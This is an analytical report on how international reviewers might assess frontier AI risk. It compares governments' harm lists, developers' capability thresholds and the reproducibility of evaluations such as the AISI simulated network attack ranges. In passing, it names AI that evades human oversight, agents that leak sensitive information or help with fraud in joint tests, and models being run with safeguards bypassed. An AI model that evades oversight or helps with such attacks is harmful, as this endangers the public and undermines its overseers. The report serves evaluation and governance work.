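Values are harder to change with research. No experiment can establish whether four million people losing $500 each is better or worse than one accident that kills 60. Ziosi and colleagues point out that assessors decide which impacts to emphasise when they set the scope, before they have measured anything. Ziosi and colleagues themselves give priority to an international standard concerned with harm to people over a broader one that also covers an organisation's other objectives. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber and CBRN misuse and some forms of loss of control, but leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias. Both scopes are reasonable for a technical paper, but a government that adopted either would also be choosing whose problems to examine.

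A country's official values can change quickly too. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk framework, although the evidence on misinformation had not suddenly changed. If international reviewers had based their list of harms on the earlier American framework, they would have had to decide whether to follow the new one.

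Political interest is a third source of disagreement, because each government counts the other's conduct as a danger. The 2024 version of China's framework lists foreign export restrictions that cut off chips and software as a risk to AI safety. The United States imposes such restrictions on China and regards Chinese models as a possible channel for foreign influence. Just Security interprets China's support for international cooperation on AI partly as a response to American export controls. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

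One way to detect political interest is to change the company's nationality and see whether the verdict changes. If official propaganda in a chatbot is a hazard, reviewers should test both American and Chinese models for the positions of both governments. California's definition raises a similar problem because it excludes lawful activity by the US federal government. A state legislature has good legal reasons not to regulate the federal government, but the definition omits the main concern of a foreign official worried about American military AI.

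Many governments are more interested in access to AI than in either list of dangers. According to Brookings, governments in United Nations consultations ranked help in building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. China presents itself as a partner that can narrow the gap between countries, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June 2026 supporting a pro-growth approach.

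### Starting with the overlap

The review could begin with the harms that most governments already recognise. CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in the European code, the two American state laws and China's framework. CAISI's remit covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement whose examples of severe risk included AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight.

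The United States and China also share concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which discusses unofficial talks between the two countries. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In November the two governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, as Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) noted.

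These harms also cross borders. An engineered pathogen released in one country could reach others within days, so foreign governments have a stake in the AI developer's precautions. They would find it harder to justify sending experts to check how a model treats another country's job applicants.

But the definitions under these shared headings overlap only in part. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to shut down hospital computers across a country, causing $3 billion in damage. The European code covers large-scale attacks of this kind, but California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes this one because people directed the model. For biological risk, California requires expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, while the European code includes accidents. Reviewers who agreed only on the words "cyber", "biological" and "loss of control" would still have to define each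 harm themselves.

The main objection to starting there is that it leaves out the harms many countries care about most. Job losses, discrimination and manipulation affect countries that have no frontier developer and may never face an AI-assisted biological attack. Their governments would help pay for reviews of dangers that mainly concern the United States, China and a few others. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) raises the related worry that existential fears may be overshadowing immediate threats. A review confined to the overlap would not cover the $2 billion fraud wave.

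The objection is stronger for some priorities than for others. Building AI capacity does not reduce a particular hazard, and reviewers could not provide it by inspecting a developer, but governments may expect it in return for supporting a review system. The IAEA offers its members help with medicine and farming as well as safety and inspections, so countries without reactors have a reason to join. Reviewers could test for discrimination, but national authorities can deal with much of it under their own laws. That reason applies less to fraud, because the criminals, the victims and the developer may all be in different countries.

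Governments could agree on a core list of harms that every review covers and let the host country add others. The European code already takes a similar approach, requiring companies to assess four specific risks and look for more. This would work for discrimination or fraud, since a visiting expert can test for either without sharing the host's politics, but it would not work for every addition. For example, a Chinese host might ask the team to check that a model never criticised the Communist Party, and a European expert might consider a model that passed more dangerous than one that failed.

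## Capability thresholds and why developers' thresholds disagree

Almost every government lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers of AI, so international reviewers could reasonably start with those. To judge a model, they would also need an acceptance value for each danger. Governments have mostly left frontier developers to set these values, and the developers use capability thresholds.

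### From a feared attack to a threshold

A capability threshold uses a model's abilities as a proxy for its risk, because a developer can test some of those abilities before release but cannot measure the risk directly. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies infer risk from ability.

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a severe outcome, such as an attack that shuts down a city's power supply. It lists the steps an attacker would have to take and identifies which ones currently stop most would-be attackers. Suppose the hardest step is writing code to exploit a software flaw that nobody has reported. The developer then sets its threshold at the ability to write such code and chooses tests for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or restrict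 access.

This works only if the developer has identified the obstacle that limits attacks. If the main obstacle is instead collecting a ransom without being caught, a model could cross the threshold and cause few extra attacks. A model below the threshold could still help thousands of unskilled criminals with easier crimes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

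Companies could set thresholds on risk itself, but nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities this would require. They could instead set thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and are the most common type for cyber risk.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Three of the 20 were Chinese: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

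The commitments set no thresholds. Each company could define its own based on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as it explained its choice and it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed the threshold. Every company therefore promised governments that it would have an acceptance value, but there was no agreement on what that value would be or how to measure against it. A common number would have been hard to justify with the evidence available in 2024, and some companies might have refused to sign.

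*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the practices of developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It named no framework for any of these three, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments.

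The closest Chinese counterpart is a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The laboratory is a state-backed institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI is a Beijing safety consultancy. Ziosi and colleagues count the framework among the independent proposals for managing frontier AI risk.

### How the thresholds compare

The table paraphrases four developers' thresholds. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The others date from 2025.

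| Developer | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a known type of weapon; replacing scarce experts in creating a new one | Replacing all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Giving novices meaningful help with known threats | Giving every researcher the equivalent of a skilled mid-career engineer |
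| OpenAI, "Critical" | Doing this against hardened targets without human help | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Research ability beyond that of humans, or progress at five times the 2024 pace |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, for attackers with low to medium resources | Speeding up AI progress substantially, or automating any Google AI research team |
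| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A red line and an earlier yellow line | A red line and an earlier yellow line | A red line and an earlier yellow line |

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's. The three American developers' lower biological thresholds are also close in meaning, but the upper ones are much harder to match, partly because Google DeepMind has no equivalent.

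Companies may use similar wording for different standards. Several ask whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined how much help that is. There is also little agreement on what counts as a well-defended target. Some companies include harms that others omit. Meta, for example, listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud among its cyber thresholds. The hypothetical $2 billion fraud wave would fit that description but probably wouldn't meet any of the cyber thresholds in the table.

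Developers worry that AI systems able to automate AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic's threshold specifies a doubling of the pace of AI progress, OpenAI's Critical threshold a fivefold increase, and Google DeepMind's a "substantial" one. If AI made progress three times as fast as before, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the increase was substantial.

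Anthropic admitted that its threshold of doubling the rate of progress "has proven difficult to operationalize". Doubling means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in training resources, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The company must also think it plausible that automation caused much of the speedup and that progress will keep accelerating. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

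The Shanghai laboratory uses its two lines to divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one in the red zone calls for suspending development or deployment. The zones resemble the Swiss rules on core damage frequency, which call for more urgent action when the result is worse. Assessors consider a model's abilities, the source of the threat and the setting in which people will use the model. In its 2025 tests, the laboratory found that no model crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk.

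### Ability or expected harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns what would happen as a result. Expected harm is the number of attempts $N$, times the chance $P$ that each succeeds, times the harm $h$ per success:

$$\text{Expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

Suppose criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If everyone could use a new model that raised the success rate to 4%, the expected harm would rise to $200 million. If the developer gave the model only to 50 vetted security firms, the increase would be close to zero unless someone stole or misused the model.

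Because the model's ability is the same in both cases, a reviewer using OpenAI's wording would reach the same verdict in each, while one using Google DeepMind's could reach different verdicts. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

A threshold based on expected harm reflects restrictions on access, but a reviewer must trust estimates of how many criminals will try, how often they will succeed and how well the restrictions will hold. Google DeepMind also gives no figure for "severe scale", so its reviewers could calculate that a model would add $100 million of harm a year and still not know whether it had reached the threshold.

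### Baselines and marginal risk

Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline. For OpenAI's High biological threshold, the baseline is the tools available in 2021. For Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, it is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's baseline is having no generative AI, and Amazon's is other publicly available research and tools.

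The choice of baseline can decide the result. The table applies different baselines to a hypothetical attack in which an attacker with a new model has a 5% chance of success.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 4 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 2% | 3 |
| A rival's public model today | 4% | 1 |

A fixed baseline year is useful for tracking how much danger AI has added overall. But a would-be attacker whom one company turns away will use a rival's model if one is available, rather than the tools of 2021. Withholding the new model would then lower that person's chance of success by only one percentage point. Companies make this argument when they justify a release by its marginal risk.

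The argument is sound for one company's decision but dangerous if every company relies on it, because small additions to risk accumulate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measured risk relative to competitors, and it warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. A nuclear operator, by contrast, could not justify exceeding a dose limit by pointing out that another plant had done so.

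Meta's framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarised it in 2025, called for the company to stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies built equally dangerous models at the same time, neither model would uniquely enable the scenario. But Meta also had a lower threshold: it would not release a model that gave significant uplift.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

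Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It made the change because it thinks that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

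Anthropic still has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it relies on marginal risk because the danger from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. The policy also contains conditional promises. For instance, if Anthropic had a clear lead with a model past its automated research threshold, it would delay further work until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

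### Who decides that a model has crossed

Each of the three American companies decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve if marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Google DeepMind refers the decision to an "appropriate" governance body within the company.

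Many other frameworks are less clear. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not identify who would make the final decision. An international reviewer could ask for the evidence but might not know whose judgement to examine.

California's SB 53 gives these private choices some legal force, because the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. But the law sets no common threshold, so a company with a precise threshold may take on more legal risk than a competitor with a vague one. This gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds.

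### Two models in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show how much a threshold can determine what a company does. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than its predecessors. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk. The company then introduced safeguards, started a trusted access programme and published the test results. Anterola and colleagues call this a functioning threshold commitment, because OpenAI had set the condition in advance, found that the model met it and acted.

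In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, although such small samples leave considerable uncertainty. Based on this comparison, Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. It triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

Anthropic's policy covered cyberattacks until February, but without a working threshold. The earlier version described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and added that neither the exact threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear. The Frontier Model Forum still listed this wording on 13 February. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February, the same day it made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. The old wording had set no specific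 safeguards, so Anthropic did not escape any by dropping it, although the timing looks suspicious.

Anthropic's voluntary policy had no threshold for cyber risk, but the company has a separate framework to comply with SB 53. That framework covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by capability.

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic explains in the card that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same abilities if the model were widely available, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, who would use it to secure their software.

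In Anterola and colleagues' account, the two companies responded differently to the same capability because only one had a formal threshold. This describes the procedure accurately but could mislead readers about how cautious each company was. Anthropic kept its model from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. Anthropic's restriction was stricter, but a reviewer who looked only at which thresholds the models had triggered would have missed it.

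So a company without a threshold may still act carefully, but a threshold lets outsiders know in advance what the company should do. OpenAI's reviewers could compare its conduct with a published rule, while Anthropic's could only judge whether its reasons were good. A company can also lift a voluntary restriction without meeting any stated condition. In June 2026, Anthropic offered a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). That may have been reasonable, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to check it against.

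One episode can't establish how either company would behave if it had more to lose by being cautious. Companies with thresholds also don't always wait for proof that a model has crossed them. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In practice, developers use thresholds more like nuclear safety targets, which guide judgement, than like limits.

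### Biological thresholds that Anthropic would not read literally

Anthropic had a different problem with its biological thresholds in the same month. In the system card for another model, Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model had passed the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. The system card for Mythos Preview says the same.

At the time, the upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help if the threshold's wording was taken at face value. But it concluded that Opus 4.7 had not passed the threshold, because this "very literal reading" did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. Anterola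 and colleagues summarise Anthropic's position as being that the wording was a poor proxy for the risk.

Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold in May 2026. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to creating a new weapon. A well-funded team must be able to use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that only saves experts time would meet the old wording, read literally, but not the new wording.

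The new wording describes the danger more precisely, since almost any good research tool gives scientists significant help. It also raised a threshold that the company's models had already passed, if the old wording is read literally. An outsider could fairly see this as a correction or as loosening the rule after the models had reached its limit. Anthropic publishes its old versions with a record of changes, so reviewers can at least examine what it changed and ask why.

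Assessments still required judgement after the revision. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model passed the lower threshold but not the upper one.

### Computing power as a trigger

Lawmakers have tried to avoid these arguments by basing thresholds on the computing power used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.

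Engineers can estimate the total before training starts. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be above the European line and well below the Californian one.

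Computing power can serve as a common measure, unlike "significant help", because two auditors with the same records should get almost the same total. But legal thresholds based on computing power only determine which models or companies have extra duties. They are not acceptance values, since a model can be safe enough to release above the threshold or dangerous below it.

The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the Californian line, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the European line too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December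 2026), Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would put them below the Californian line.

A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but it would also become outdated and could burden small developers in the meantime. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes combining a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a company size test of more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. The proposed rules would cover cyber risk, for which Anthropic's own voluntary policy has no threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power as a first filter and then comparing a model's abilities with those of a reference model. This would keep the convenience of counting operations, but developers and governments would still have to agree on the tests.

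### The case for flexible thresholds

Developers have good reasons not to keep the same thresholds and tests for years, because tests quickly become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every problem that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so the company concluded that the test was no longer informative enough about the best models. A framework that required a certain Cybench score could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from a stronger successor.

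Anthropic gives similar reasons for its move away from detailed rules. In 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, arguing that predefined tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. It now also considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and thinks a developer should instead make a strong argument that its model is safe, using the best evidence available at the time.

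The research organisation GovAI defends the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It adds that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

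The argument for flexibility is strongest for tests, which become outdated for technical reasons. It is weaker for the baseline year and the harm a threshold is meant to prevent, since neither has to change when a new model scores 100% on an old test. A company can replace its questions about pathogens every few months and still measure uplift against the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic acknowledges that its approach has a drawback, because one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It concludes that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It also wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence.

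Those third parties would have to keep up with frequent changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Nuclear follow-up teams deal with revised standards by judging old findings against the old text. AI reviewers could do the same by checking each release against the policy in force when it came out, but they would then struggle to compare two models from the same company, let alone models from different companies.

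## Whether two reviewers testing the same AI model get the same result

Reviewers can apply a capability threshold only if they can tell whether a model has reached it. Two teams that test the same AI model can get very different scores without either making a mistake, because the score also depends on how they run the test. Laboratories measuring the same radioactive source, by contrast, should get nearly the same reading.

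Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published unusually detailed results from one such test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must do the rest itself. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

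### What a score depends on besides the model

A language model only produces text, so testers need software that runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. They write the model's instructions (the prompt) and choose which tools it can use. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one run, including its reasoning. They decide how many times to repeat the test, whether the model can submit more than one answer, and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong.

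Testers can also run a model with its safeguards on or off. A public chatbot may refuse to help with an attack, so a reviewer with an ordinary account measures what the developer lets people do. Testing the model with its safeguards off measures what it could do for someone who got around them. Governments may want both results, but nobody should compare one model's score with safeguards on to another's with safeguards off.

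The result also depends on which version of the model the reviewers test. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The earlier one completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. Two reviewers testing "Mythos Preview" a few weeks apart could therefore correctly report success rates of 30% and 60%.

The choice of score can change which model looks better. In the results that Anterola and colleagues compiled, Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often as GPT-5.5, but both averaged 22 steps. Mythos Preview's six complete attacks account for 192 of the 220 steps it took over ten runs, so the other four runs would have averaged only seven steps each. That is possible, but the table may combine the average from the earlier version with the completions from the newer one.

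### What ten runs can show

A model may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers have to estimate its true success rate from a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For $k$ completions in $n$ runs, the exact interval runs from $p_L$, the rate at which $k$ or more completions would occur only 2.5% of the time, to $p_U$, the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

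$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The table applies this to results from The Last Ones.

| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

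The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview overlap between 0.26 and 0.56. Chance could plausibly explain the gap between the two models, though overlap alone does not prove that they are equally good. If both models really succeeded 40% of the time, their combined rate, two sets of ten runs would differ by four or more completions about 11% of the time. Two reviewers who each ran the same model ten times in exactly the same way would see a difference that large just as often, if that model also succeeded 40% of the time.

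Even the figure for GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues report two completions, citing OpenAI's system card, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three and doesn't explain the difference. With three completions, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.65.

A model that fails ten test runs in a row may still be able to complete the attack. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of ten failures is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 2.5% until $p$ reaches about 0.31. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten runs 35% of the time. A reviewer who saw those failures might report that the model could not complete the attack, but a criminal who kept trying with the same model would need only about ten attempts on average.

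Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 below 5% after it failed all 10 runs. The runs alone cannot support this, since it would take 72 straight failures to bring the top of the confidence interval below 5%. The model averaged 16 steps, which suggests that it was seldom close to finishing, but that is a judgement about the attack and does not follow from the interval.

More runs would narrow the intervals. If the models had completed 20 and 60 of 100 runs, the intervals would be 0.13 to 0.29 and 0.50 to 0.70, which do not overlap. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, so 90 more would have cost under $8,000. Newer models may cost more, and some runs take days, but the price is small given the importance of the decisions that governments might base on the result.

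More runs on one network show only how a model performs on that network. AISI's second simulated network, or range, called Cooling Tower, was harder for the newer Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer who wants to know how a model performs on company networks in general needs more networks as well as more runs.

### How scores rise with the token budget

A larger token budget lets a model explore more dead ends before it has to stop. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on The Last Ones by up to 59%. They describe no plateau, so any result would reflect the tester's budget as well as the model's ability.

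McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a more mixed pattern in AISI's data. Three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level, probably because it lacked the necessary skill, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one. So a larger budget might not have helped Mythos Preview much, at least with the same tools.

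The effect also varies between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five other sets of problems, with much larger budgets than testers normally use. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields. They rose by only 0.3 points on a set of software engineering tasks that testers already ran with generous budgets.

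Letting a model revise its answers can also raise its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 9 points if the model never learned whether it was right, and 25 points if it did. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, but a doctor asking about a rare disease may not find out whether the answer was right. Testers therefore need to give the model the feedback it would get in the situation they are worried about.

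McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows how performance changes with the token budget, instead of a single score. A reviewer with a budget of 10 million tokens could then compare results with one who had 100 million. The curve would also help governments think about different attackers, since the low end shows what a criminal with little money could do and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do.

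AISI gives models a fixed budget of only 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over several years, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so the understatement may be growing. Two reviewers who use the same small budget could therefore get the same result and both underestimate the danger.

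### When governments tested the same models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brought together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union in November 2024. China is not a member. Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. They chose easy public tests because they were studying the procedure rather than the model.

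Teams from Singapore, the United States and Britain gave the same model the same set of school mathematics problems, each preceded by eight worked examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on how long the model's reasoning could be and to the software that extracted the final answer from its text. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. The British score was 94.8%.

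On a reading test that included some unanswerable questions, the American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the scores differed because of the prompts, not because of a fault. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. The other teams had used basic instructions, though Singapore had also supplied four examples. An American reviewer could therefore report a score above 80 and a British reviewer one below 75. The right figure would depend on whether they wanted to measure the model's best performance or its performance with an ordinary prompt.

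Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results without naming the models.

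One part of the third exercise used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The safer of the two agents passed at most 57% of the tests in any language, and the other at most 35%. The teams also used two AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. These models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. Two reviewers who chose different graders could therefore report different levels of safety from the same transcripts.

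In the cybersecurity part, British, Australian and European teams began with the same settings of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed a few settings to measure their effect. A setting that makes answers more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Changing a single tool or prompt had little effect. The models ran into faults in the simulated computers in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers' setup may have caused some of those failures.

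Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, so a reviewer in 2025 could have concluded that 2.5 million was enough. The teams warned that this might not apply to more capable models. Less than a year later, the best models were using up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. A procedure that teams have shown to be sound can become outdated when a new model comes out.

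### What the network has standardised

In 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turned to written guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members had agreed on by the start of the year. They agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. Members and industry representatives had not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be, or on whether every test needed a theory of how the ability it measured could lead to harm.

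The first full guidance, *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. It is less strict about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Evaluators who want to find a model's best performance can adjust the prompt, but they should record each change and its effect. The guidance also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a sample of answers.

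This would have helped with both problems from 2024. The teams would have agreed on how to extract answers from the mathematics test, and would have had to state whether they were measuring the model's best or typical performance on the reading test.

But the guidance covers only tests that a computer can score, such as sets of questions. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Reviewers of cyber and biological risks would rely heavily on these. The guidance also does not explain how to interpret results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul that month, describes no new joint test but says that agents will get particular attention next.

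### When models outgrow a test

Evaluators call a test saturated once the best models pass it nearly every time, as Mythos Preview did with Cybench. AISI's own shorter hacking tasks were saturated by spring 2026. The six longest would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could then tell that the model was very capable, but not how much harder a task it could have solved.

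AISI responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones contained weaknesses its designers had planted for a model to find. Zero Energy had stronger security, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that it had no planted route to compromise.

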